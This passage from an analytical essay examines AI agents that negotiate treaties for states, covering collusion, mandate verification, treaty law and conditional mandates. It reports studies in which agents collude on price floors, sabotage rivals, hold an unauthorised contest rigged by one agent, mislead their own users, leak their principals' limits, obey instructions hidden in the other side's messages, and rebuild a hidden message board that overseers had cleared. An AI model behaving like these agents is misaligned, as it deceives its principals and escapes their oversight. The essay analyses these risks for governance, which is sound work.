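The agents could still have done harm in two ways. If other states learn that A's agents give way, a limit of 60 will no longer win concessions in A's next negotiation. The ministry may also have signed the deal on the basis of false information. An agent that reports "B's limit is 60 too, so I suggest 50 and need your approval" has only made a proposal. But if it falsely claims that B's parliament will never go beyond 50, it takes the decision away from ministers who might have held out for another week.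 The most useful test is therefore whether the agents hide from their governments how they reached the deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise describes collusion as generally secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. The test won't settle every case. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation, known as the "boundary problem", among the open challenges.

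Two other behaviours can produce the same 50–50 deal without collusion. An agent may be biased towards reaching some agreement, whoever it faces. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested six models and suggests that they may overlook profitable opportunities and default to balanced agreements. Or two copies of one model may reach 50–50 because they reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies tend to converge on the same focal action, the choice that stands out as obvious.

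A ministry could partly separate these explanations by running practice talks against different opponents, all with a limit of 60:

| A's agent | Human opponent | A copy of itself, no private channel | A copy of itself, private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its mandate | no deal | no deal | no deal |
| Is biased towards any deal | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Reasons like its copy | no deal | 50–50 | 50–50 |
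| Colludes by exchanging messages | no deal | no deal | 50–50 |

An honest compromise doesn't appear in the table because it stays within the mandate. If the limits were 40 instead of 60, a faithful agent could also settle at 50, and its government would have no complaint.

Real results would be less clear-cut because collusion can be tacit, meaning the parties coordinate without communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that this category may be less distinct for AI systems, whose choices can match because they share an origin as well as because they exchange messages.

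### Price floors and truces

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

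These agents were loyal to their principals, the sellers, who gained while their customers paid more. If the agents of two gas exporters did the same thing, the importing country would pay more. The game therefore shows that agents coordinate readily, but not that they would do so against their own governments. The agreed price floors are stronger evidence of coordination than the matching prices, since competing petrol stations match prices too.

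A second experiment more closely resembled two governments with incompatible mandates. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew about the others. The copies all soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

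With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. But more capable models weren't always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. A government should want this from an agent whose mandate turns out to be impossible. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language performed best, though no user had agreed to one. The losers handed over the software and gave up on their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust expected to win, and had looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured it.

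Two deadlocked agents could do the same with the gas field by agreeing to divide it by how much lies on each side of the border. This would look fair, but the agent that suggested it would probably have already worked out each side's share. However, Anthropic's agents had no orders to refuse a compromise, and all were copies of one model. Agents with explicit limits or from rival companies might behave differently.

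### When both states hire the same model

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents on the two sides of an interaction already often use the same family of models, partly because users want one of the few most capable ones. Two neighbouring states with no AI industry of their own could easily end up with the same negotiator, though the United States and China would be very unlikely to share one.

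An agent that knows its opponent thinks as it does may cooperate for selfish reasons. For the two litigants in the earlier example, fighting normally pays better than sharing evidence. But suppose that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability $b$, and otherwise fights. Fighting then brings 35, while sharing brings 50 if the opponent shares too and 15 if not, so sharing is better if

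$$50b+15(1-b)>35$$

which is true when $b$ is above about 57 percent. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its opponent's choice.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a similar dilemma and told them how alike the two players were, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When they weren't told about similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o refused to cooperate essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, with the full switch happening somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when similarity was 80 percent, then fell to zero by 100 percent similarity. In their written reasoning, the models mainly discussed their own payoffs and hardly mentioned the total for both players.

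If both litigants' agents reason this way, both clients gain, so this kind of cooperation isn't collusion. It becomes a problem when a government has ordered its agent to hold out for 60, but the agent decides that both sides should settle for 50 because its copy would hold out too. An opponent could also exploit this reasoning. Some models cooperated more even when the similarity score was random noise, so B might gain by telling A's agent that the two agents are alike and then bargaining as hard as it can.

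Copies can also make each other worse off. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* finds that identical reasoning hurts two players when they need to do different things, because nothing determines which of them does what. If the pipeline can come ashore in only one country, two copies may both insist on having it or both give it up. Anthropic's agents also all defected at the same moment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which hurt them all.

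Shared mistakes may be the more ordinary danger. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on one programming project, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If a draft treaty doesn't say who pays for a gas leak, two copies of a model are likely to overlook it for the same reason, while two lawyers from different countries would miss different things.

### Agents that please the wrong side

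An agent can also help the other side without the other side's cooperation. Developers train AI models to help whoever they are talking to, and in a negotiation that is the opponent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman selling a used car. She tells her agent not to reveal that she would take $12,000, and to walk away below $11,500. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent says $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that she is pretty motivated.

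Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations like this one. Nine failed their principal in less than 20 percent of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they were so guarded that they refused their principal's reasonable requests, such as for a summary of the principal's notes. On new test cases, the better group still leaked a secret in 18 percent of runs and a private limit in 9 percent. Clearer instructions and further training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. A ministry that trains its agent never to reveal anything may therefore get one that withholds information from the ministry too.

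Keeping an official in contact with the agent makes it bargain harder. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another AI model. Their 11,200 runs covered seven games and eight models, with the same model on both sides. Agents with a user present earned 13.7 percent more on average, made more offers and conceded in smaller steps. The gains came from games that were mainly about price, and two games about trading several kinds of goods showed no significant gain.

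The agents also became less honest. The share that presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand rose from 2.9 to 17.4 percent. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the user's agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. If both agents do this, two governments that would each accept 45 can each face a demand for 60 that the other government never made.

In 14.3 percent of runs, the agent misled or improperly pressured its own user. One agent told its user that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. To a ministry, this would look just like Tirole's bribed envoy, but the other side played no part in it. The rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misleading the user brought no measurable gain.

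Users who answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you" got no higher payouts, and their agents still misbehaved towards them in 8.6 percent of runs. An official who approves whatever the agent suggests may therefore contribute very little, while giving the agent someone to mislead. The users in this experiment couldn't see the messages between the two agents, but a ministry can and should read them.

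### What the risk of collusion does to a hawkish mandate

In the earlier game of Chicken, B did best to accept 20 once A had appointed a hawk with a limit of 60. If two hawks would ignore their mandates and settle at 50–50 with probability $c$, B can expect $50c$ from sending a hawk of its own, which is more than 20 when $c$ is above 40 percent. If $c$ is 50 percent, B sends a hawk, and A's expected payoff drops from 80 to 25. A's mandate can fail to deter B merely because B suspects that A's agent will give way.

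A government that fears its agent will side with the other state's agent can tighten its agent's mandate, choose a model unlike the other side's, or require human approval. Tightening the mandate is the easiest option, but it can rule out good deals. For example, code that enforces a minimum of 60, much like Tirole's fixed rules, would also reject a deal at 55 that comes with cheap electricity worth 20.

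Two agents are less likely to cooperate in any way if they run on different models. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most models cooperate with other models no more than with copies of themselves. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma, but when they were paired with a small, uncooperative model, both sides defected. Defection would break up a conspiracy between agents, but it would also end the cooperation that helped both litigants.

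A single unwilling agent can also block an explicit conspiracy. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret alliance with another player and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten accepted at least 98 percent of the time. Since both partners had to agree, a model that always refused blocked every alliance it was offered. But the two models that refused the unfair offer accepted about half the time or more when the wording was neutral, so a ministry shouldn't rely on a single test in which a model refuses.

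Removing private channels is sensible but may not be enough. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes OpenAI agents that set up a hidden message board during a test. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

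He also warns that training against one failure can produce another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to each other. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this behaviour partly to that training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without it. A government that asks a developer for an agent that can't be persuaded may get one that starts needless fights.

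Human approval, whose other drawbacks came up earlier, catches a collusive deal only if officials see the real record of the talks.

### Whether softer agents would prevent breakdowns

One could argue that governments should welcome agents that compromise despite tough mandates. Ministers choose such mandates for strategic or political reasons and sometimes misjudge the other side. Two agents that settle at 50 spare both states a breakdown that neither wanted.

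The trouble is that governments will take this into account when they write the mandates. Suppose again that two hawks with limits of 60 settle with probability $c$, and that neither government can predict which agent the other will send. If each sends a hawk with probability $p$, a hawk and a faithful agent are equally good when

$$80(1-p)+50cp=50(1-p)+20p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.6}{1-c}$$

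Once $c$ reaches 40 percent, both states always send hawks.

| Chance that two hawks settle | Chance that each state sends a hawk | Agreement rate | Each state's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 64% | 32 |
| 20% | 75% | 55% | 27.5 |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| 64% | 100% | 64% | 32 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |

Agents that occasionally rescue a deal make breakdowns more common, because they encourage both governments to be reckless. Softening helps only if it rescues the deal more than 64 percent of the time. If it always does, the states get the same 50–50 split that two faithful agents would have reached. Anthropic's truce rates for disputes between coding agents fall above or below 64 percent depending on the model, but such disputes are only a rough guide to diplomacy.

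The argument for softer agents is therefore strongest when both governments know that the agents reliably compromise. Neither government then gains much from a hawkish mandate. Secret softening is harder to defend, because a government that discovers it will tighten the next mandate or replace the agent. An agent that finds the two mandates incompatible can avoid most of these problems by stopping before the talks collapse, telling its ministers why, and giving them a 50–50 draft to accept or reject.

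## Verifying mandates and making them conditional

Suppose state A announces an AI agent that will refuse anything under 60 of the 100 units of gain from the gas field. State B could doubt five different claims in this announcement:

1. A has given the agent authority to negotiate.
2. The model that A named is the one at the table.
3. Its instructions are the ones that A showed to B.
4. Nobody will change the model or the instructions before the talks end.
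5. Sixty is A's true limit, so A would rather have no deal than accept 59.

A hawkish mandate can work even if B doubts that 60 is A's true limit, as long as B believes everything else on the list. But an honest state that just wants B to know what it could make alone needs B to believe that its stated limit is true, which no technology can prove. Verification can therefore help a hawkish state more than an honest one.

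### What each kind of proof establishes

The simplest tool is a signed mandate, a document that carries A's digital signature. B can check mathematically that whoever signed it held A's secret key. This is good evidence that A authorised the agent, but A could later sign a different one.

Attestation is technical evidence that a particular program with particular instructions is the one running. In the usual design, a processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. B compares the signed hash with the hash of a copy it has already examined. If the attestation covers the instructions and A has changed even one character of them, the hashes won't match. B has to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the company is in A or one of A's allies.

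A cryptographic proof can show that a computation followed a certain rule without revealing all of its inputs. For example, A could deposit a sealed version of its limit before the talks and later prove that its agent applied that limit to every offer. B could also send engineers to read the code, test a copy of the system and look for hidden connections.

| Claim | Best available evidence | What B still can't rule out |
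|---|---|---|
| A authorised the agent | A signed mandate | A stolen key, or a newer mandate |
| The named model is running | Attestation | A flaw in the chip, or a second system that can overrule the first |
| The instructions are genuine | Attestation or a cryptographic proof that covers them | Further orders that reach the agent during the talks |
| Nothing will change | Repeated attestation, with outsiders controlling updates | Ministers who make a deal without the agent |
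| The limit is true | Inspection of wells and accounts, for part of the claim | Secret plans, and what ministers would really accept |

Outsiders can help keep a mandate fixed. For example, A could divide the key for updating its agent between its own ministry and a neutral country, so that neither could change the instructions alone. Leskelä describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which AI systems that can't understand each other jointly build a far more capable arbitrator just to verify commitments. Running it might take more resources than the commitments are worth. It would take fewer to find a third party that both sides already understand and trust, and let it vouch for each to the other.

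*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for commerce, between proof of what the principal authorised, proof of which data the agent used, proof that the promised rule produced the offer, and a record linking later feedback to the deal. When a claim depends on authority, data and execution together, Xie multiplies their coverage. If each of the three proofs covers 90 percent of what matters, their combined coverage is only 73 percent.

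Xie also distinguishes attesting a signal, which shows what information an agent received, from attesting execution, which shows that it followed its stated rule. Suppose A is selling B the right to run a pipeline, and A's agent promises to leave B 40 percent of the pipeline's value. It estimates that value at 100, so it asks for 60. B's agent also has orders to keep 40 percent for B, but it estimates the value at 90, so it will pay at most 54. The agents fail to agree even though they follow the same rule.

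Attesting execution would prove to B that A's agent had kept its promise. Attesting the signal would prove that A's data pointed to 100, which might raise B's own estimate, but neither attestation would prove what the pipeline is worth.

The same is true of a limit. Attestation can show that the agent's instructions gave 60 as the limit, but not that 60 is A's true limit, because A's ministry could have given its own agent a false one. The true figure depends partly on wells that A hasn't drilled yet and on how much its ministers would give up to avoid a quarrel.

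A state can partly prove its limit when the limit depends on something physical. Suppose B says it could make at least 50 by drilling alone. Meters that both states trust could sign the readings from B's wells. B could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the readings imply an income of at least 50 without revealing the readings themselves. But B chooses which facts to prove, and it would have no reason to prove that its government is desperate for a deal.

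An agent may also disobey instructions that everyone can verify. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 downloadable models in 1,435 simulated consumer negotiations. Depending on the model, the agents revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, and made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent. When the other side hid instructions in its messages, the agents followed those instructions 5 to 57 percent of the time.

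In these negotiations, Liu took a simple rule-based agent that captured 70 percent of the available gain above its limit, and had it state that limit in one added sentence. Its gain fell to zero because the other side offered exactly the limit and refused to go higher. Liu made this opponent harsher than today's AI negotiators and ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best current systems would probably do better. Still, B can't conclude from an attested limit of 60 that A's agent will hold out for 60, and may think it worthwhile to test the agent.

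### Authority under the law of treaties

B also needs to know whether a deal with A's agent legally binds A. Under Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a person represents a state in concluding a treaty if that person produces full powers, or if the states' practice or other circumstances show that the states meant to do without full powers. Both this rule and the convention's definition of full powers cover only people.

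The most promising solution is probably Article 11, under which a state can consent to a treaty by signature, ratification or several other listed methods, "or by any other means if so agreed". A and B could have people sign an ordinary treaty saying that matching acceptances from their two programs will bind both states on certain subjects and up to certain amounts.

Article 7 also limits what a locked mandate can achieve, because it lets heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers conclude treaties without producing full powers. Even if A uses attestation to prove that nobody can alter its agent's limit of 60, A's foreign minister can still meet B's and sign a deal at 40, so the proof doesn't commit A itself to that limit.

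Under Article 8, what a person does without authority has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. If the same rule applied to an AI agent without valid authority, A could confirm a deal that gave it 70 and disown one that gave it 35. B should therefore ask for proof of authority before making its best offer, and treat any deal it reaches with an unauthorised agent as a draft.

Under Article 14, a treaty needs ratification if its text says so, if the negotiating states have agreed on it, if the representative signs on that condition, or if the state's intention to ratify appears from the full powers or is expressed in the talks. These rules would be easy to adapt to an AI agent. A could write "subject to ratification" into the signed mandate and send it to B with its first message, so B would know from the start that the agent couldn't bind A alone.

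Under Article 47, if a representative with power to bind a state ignores a restriction on that power, the state can't use this to invalidate its consent unless it notified the other negotiating states of the restriction beforehand. Suppose A and B have agreed that their agents' acceptances are binding, and A gives its agent a secret minimum of 45. If the agent accepts 40 and a tribunal applies Article 47 by analogy, A can't escape the deal by pointing to the minimum, though it could have if it had told B about it beforehand.

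The law therefore gives A a reason to disclose its agent's limit, and A also has to disclose it for a hawkish mandate to influence B. But although the rule protects A from its agent's mistakes, it doesn't commit A to the limit. If the agent accepts 40 and A's ministers are happy with that, they can keep the deal.

### Proof makes threats believable too

Leskelä notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but also make threats more effective. Attestation works equally well for reasonable and unreasonable demands. In the earlier example where B made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A could get about 50 if B thought there was an even chance that the agent's limit was fixed. If attestation raised B's confidence to 90 percent, A could get 90.

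Yet proof can also make mandates less strict. In Xie's model, a seller chooses between a restrained pricing rule and a flexible one that lets its agent charge more when the agent thinks the buyer will pay. The buyer chooses between a strict and a permissive limit. In a numerical example, the only equilibrium without attestation has a flexible seller and a strict buyer. With attestation, the only one has a restrained seller and a permissive buyer, and the seller's payoff is 29 percent higher before the cost of attestation. Xie chose the figures to show that such a shift is possible, so the example doesn't show how common it would be.

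The effect of proof depends on why a mandate is strict. Xie's buyer is strict because it fears exploitation, so proof of the other side's restraint removes its reason to be strict. A state that sets a limit of 60 to take more from its neighbour has no such fear, and proving that limit only makes it more effective. Attestation should therefore soften mandates that are strict for defensive reasons and make those that are strict for offensive reasons more advantageous.

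Left to themselves, states probably wouldn't choose the most useful proofs. Xie finds that a seller may provide too little verification, because it ignores what the buyer saves on inspections, or too much, when the proof mainly serves to justify a higher price. Similarly, A would be eager to attest a limit of 60 but much less eager to prove that its ministers would have accepted 10.

### What happens when agents know each other's limits

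If states could prove their true limits, their agents might stop missing deals. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that this depends heavily on the model and on the rules of the negotiation.

In one of their experiments, copies of a single model played three buyers and three sellers in a double auction. Each buyer and seller wanted to trade one unit. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices at the same time, and nobody could revise a price. The highest bidder was matched with the seller asking the least, the second-highest bidder with the seller asking the second least, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

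Under partial disclosure, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Under full disclosure, each agent knew all the exact values and costs.

| Model | Share of possible gain with rankings only | Share with exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

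The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers, but some missed trades that would have benefited both because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. When given exact figures, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below their values. For example, if a buyer values the good at 80 and it costs the seller 40, a bid of 65 and an asking price of 55 lead to a trade at 60. Once each knows how much the other could concede, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller may ask for 70, so they don't trade. When both know the size of the gain, the auction becomes much like Nash's game of simultaneous demands, where the two sides can together demand more than there is to share.

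These auctions are a poor model of treaty negotiation because treaty parties can respond to a refusal. In a second experiment, one buyer and one seller exchanged up to six messages. Erdogan and colleagues compared exact figures with a statement of whether any profitable deal existed, scoring an equal split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. Exact figures raised the average score for seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, whose average rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

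Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, although its agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 percent. Whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7 percent of it when they started and 17.4 percent when the buyer did. A government that looked only at the agreement rate would think disclosure had worked perfectly.

Disclosure is most useful when there are many issues. When agents traded ten kinds of goods instead of two, disclosing exact figures increased the total gain for nine of the ten models, because the hard part was finding a good trade. Giving a mediator the exact figures also produced nearly optimal outcomes, in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rankings alone than with exact figures. States dividing one gas field may therefore only need to prove that a bargaining zone exists. They would do better to give the details to a mediator they trust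 if the treaty covers gas, electricity and fishing.

### A mandate that depends on the other side's

Besides making fixed mandates more believable, verification permits conditional mandates, whose toughness depends on the other side's mandate. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in 2004 using what game theorists call a program game. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

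*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. A player who submits anything else will face defection, so neither has a reason to change.

The same method works for the game of Chicken in which each agent has a limit of either 0 or 60. Each government gives its agent this mandate:

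1. Read the other side's attested mandate.
2. If it is identical to this one, use a limit of 0.
3. Otherwise, use a limit of 60.

A's payoff then depends on the two mandates as follows:

| A's mandate | B always uses 0 | B always uses 60 | B uses the conditional mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Always use 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 80 | 0 | 50 |

If both governments choose the conditional mandate, they split the gain 50–50. A's share would drop to 0 if it switched to a fixed limit of 60, and to 20 if it switched to a fixed limit of 0. The same is true for B, so the equal split is now stable. With unconditional mandates, either side could have raised its share from 50 to 80 by sending a hawk.

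The conditional mandate is also never worse for A than a fixed limit of 60, and it is better when B uses the conditional mandate too. A government that was going to send a hawk therefore has good reason to add the condition. But with the condition, it still takes 80 from a neighbour that sends an ordinary faithful agent.

Requiring identical text is also fragile. If B's engineers translate the mandate or add a comma, each agent treats the other as an enemy and the talks fail. A more natural mandate would tell the agent to be moderate if the other side's agent will be moderate towards it. But that seems circular, because each agent's decision depends on the other's.

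Logicians have found one way to keep two conditional programs from waiting for each other forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a program that defects unless it can find a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the permitted length is large enough, two copies of this program each find a proof and cooperate.

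Another way is to simulate the other program. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent would do against it. In the gas talks, A's agent might use a limit of 0 one time in a hundred and otherwise simulate B's agent, which may simulate A's in turn. The small chance of unconditional cooperation ends this chain after about 100 levels on average. A hawk facing this program would get 80 one time in a hundred, or 0.8 on average, so the program is almost impossible to exploit.

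These more flexible programs have a weakness in Chicken that they don't have in the prisoner's dilemma. They are moderate towards a plain faithful agent, so a government that expects to face a flexible program can safely send a faithful agent itself. That agent would also get 20 against a hawk, where a flexible program would get nothing. But if A sends a faithful agent for these reasons, B can get 80 by sending a hawk. Exact matching avoids this problem because it punishes faithful agents too.

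### Disclosing secrets on condition

A state is sometimes willing to prove its figures but worried about what the other side would do with them. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences.

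The second country has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would attack if it knew which, but it won't attack blindly, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right guess would help. A strong second country may therefore keep the inspectors out, receive an offer meant for a weak one, and go to war.

Conditional disclosure can prevent this. The second country's program checks the other program and reveals the army's strength only if the other program is committed to an agreed split for each possible strength and won't attack the weak point. Otherwise, the second country keeps its secret and resorts to a punishment. B could likewise disclose a geological survey of the gas field only to a program that couldn't use it to choose A's drilling sites.

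DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any possible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes fully efficient deals of the kind that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't apply because a party in this model can stay silent but can't disclose a false figure. The result solves the problem of making it safe for states to reveal facts they can prove, but it doesn't help them prove that a limit is true.

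One practical difficulty is that B might discover A's secrets just by reading A's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the mandates allow, and the box deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out more. The two states would still have to agree on who builds the box.

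### Making a clash less costly

Conditional mandates can also reduce the damage when agents fail to agree. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer call a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the benefit with Chicken. It is hard to say whether two players should play Chicken or each take $5, because Chicken could end in several ways. But one can recommend a version of Chicken in which each possible ending is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces.

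In the gas talks, giving the states something when two hawks clash, such as a small pilot project worth 10 to each, can make both states worse off. When a clash left them with nothing and neither could predict the other's choice, each sent a hawk 60 percent of the time and expected a payoff of 32. If a clash is worth 10, hawks become more attractive, so each state sends one 75 percent of the time and expects only 27.5.

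Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea avoids this by keeping the agents' decisions the same. Each government lets its agent choose the limit, but instructs it to choose as though a clash would still leave both states with nothing. The agents then clash as often as before, 36 percent of the time, but each state now gets 10 from a clash, which raises its average from 32 to 35.6.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs such improvements through renegotiation. Each program computes the outcome that the default programs would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs contain a renegotiation clause, they replace it with one that is better for both.

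Each ministry has a reason to cheat. If A secretly told its agent that a clash was worth 10, the agent would always choose a limit of 60, and A would average 38 instead of 35.6. The pilot project should therefore go ahead only if both states can prove what they told their agents. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Such commitments might suit governments willing to open their files after the talks but not during them.

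The method also assumes that an agent will play two games the same way if they have the same strategic structure. Current models may not, since several of the experiments on collusion found that wording changes how readily models cooperate. For example, an instruction to ignore a 10-unit consolation prize might itself make an agent bolder.

### What could go wrong with conditional mandates

Conditional mandates make an equal split stable, but they also make many other outcomes stable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the game with limits of 0 and 60, each side can guarantee itself 20, so any split from 80–20 to 20–80 can be stable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if fixed actions are an equilibrium of the original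 game, programs that always take those actions are an equilibrium of the program game. It could therefore still be an equilibrium for A always to send a hawk and B always to yield.

If A's conditional mandate demands a 60–40 split and B's demands 50–50, their agents will clash even though both are willing to cooperate. The governments would first have to negotiate a common text for the mandates. That negotiation might be easier, because a standard text could cover many future disputes and neither side would know which of those disputes it would win.

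States might also race to commit. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides bargaining into a phase when each side can still restrict the program it will use and a later phase when both programs are known. In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. This program would easily exploit a faithful agent that it could read. Readable mandates can therefore reward aggression as well as cooperation.

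DiGiovanni describes a temporary version of Schelling's tactic of not receiving messages, which a state could use until it is ready to commit to a good program. This version carries the same risk if both sides try it. He also allows for agents that commit in stages or misjudge each other, so he doesn't assume they will reach an equilibrium. That is a serious problem for the argument that an equal split is stable, because stability helps only once both states have chosen the right mandates.

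Programs are also hard to read. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, each program received its opponent's code, but analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). A later tournament let the programs safely simulate each other instead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models to interpret the other side's code without a formal proof, but the models can misread the code, and a rival could write code to mislead them.

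Modern AI agents are even harder to read, so states could keep the condition out of the model. A few lines of ordinary code would compare the mandates, choose a limit of 0 or 60 and block any deal below it. The model would bargain within that limit, and B would need to understand only the code. But in Liu's test on one model, a guard written in code did little to make the model more faithful to its principal overall.

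Partial information may sometimes be enough to support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated the prisoner's dilemma with programs that had only a rough idea of what they faced, and more transparency led to more cooperation. They were worried about collusion, and states should be too, because letting two agents read each other's mandates could also help them cooperate against their governments.

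Finally, a minister might secretly override the program. One obstacle DiGiovanni and Clifton list for their scheme is that it is hard to show that the shared code really governs an agent's behaviour. In Chicken, A's ministers would also have a motive to interfere, because if B sends a hawk, A's conditional mandate leaves A with nothing, while its ministers could override it and accept 20.

But a conditional mandate can survive more doubt than a hawkish one. Suppose B thinks there is a probability $r$ that A's ministers will step in after a clash and let B have 80. If A has sent a plain hawk, B can take 20 by yielding or gamble on sending its own hawk, so it yields only if

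$$20>80r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<25\%$$

If A has a conditional mandate, B can get 50 by adopting the same mandate, so it cooperates if

$$50>80r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<62.5\%$$

States are likely to have only imperfect verification, which favours conditional mandates over threats. If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A's ministers would give in, a hawkish mandate fails to deter B, but a conditional one still works.

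### Mediating the choice of agents

States could also ask a mediator to influence which agents they send. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that choosing AI agents is itself a game, and that a mediator should sometimes change the game's rules.

In one of their examples, two parties choose between a good model and a cheap one for contract talks, and the second party can also use a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second party uses the tool and each gets 3.90. They would have got 3.91 and 4.23 with good models and no tool. If a mediator bans the tool, they still choose cheap models but get 4.62 and 3.85, so their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. However, the second party ends up slightly worse off, and a sovereign state in that position could refuse to take part.

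Several of Madmon and Tennenholtz's methods would work in the gas-field game. A mediator could ban limits above 40. Both states would then send moderate hawks and split the gain 50–50. The mediator could also fine any state that sends an agent with a limit of 60. If the choice is between limits of 0 and 60, a fine of just over 30 makes the lower limit better whatever the other side does, so neither state would have to pay it. Both methods require the mediator to verify the agents' limits, though it wouldn't need to know whether they were the states' true limits.

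A coin toss would work without inspection. The mediator publicly tosses a coin and recommends that the winner send a hawk and the loser a faithful agent. The loser gets 20 by following the recommendation and nothing by sending a hawk too. The winner gets 80 by following it and 50 by being moderate. Neither has a reason to disobey, so the talks never fail, and each expects 50 before the toss. But few ministers would want to tell their parliament that they gave up 80 percent of a gas field on a coin toss, so states would accept this more readily for many small disputes than for one large one.

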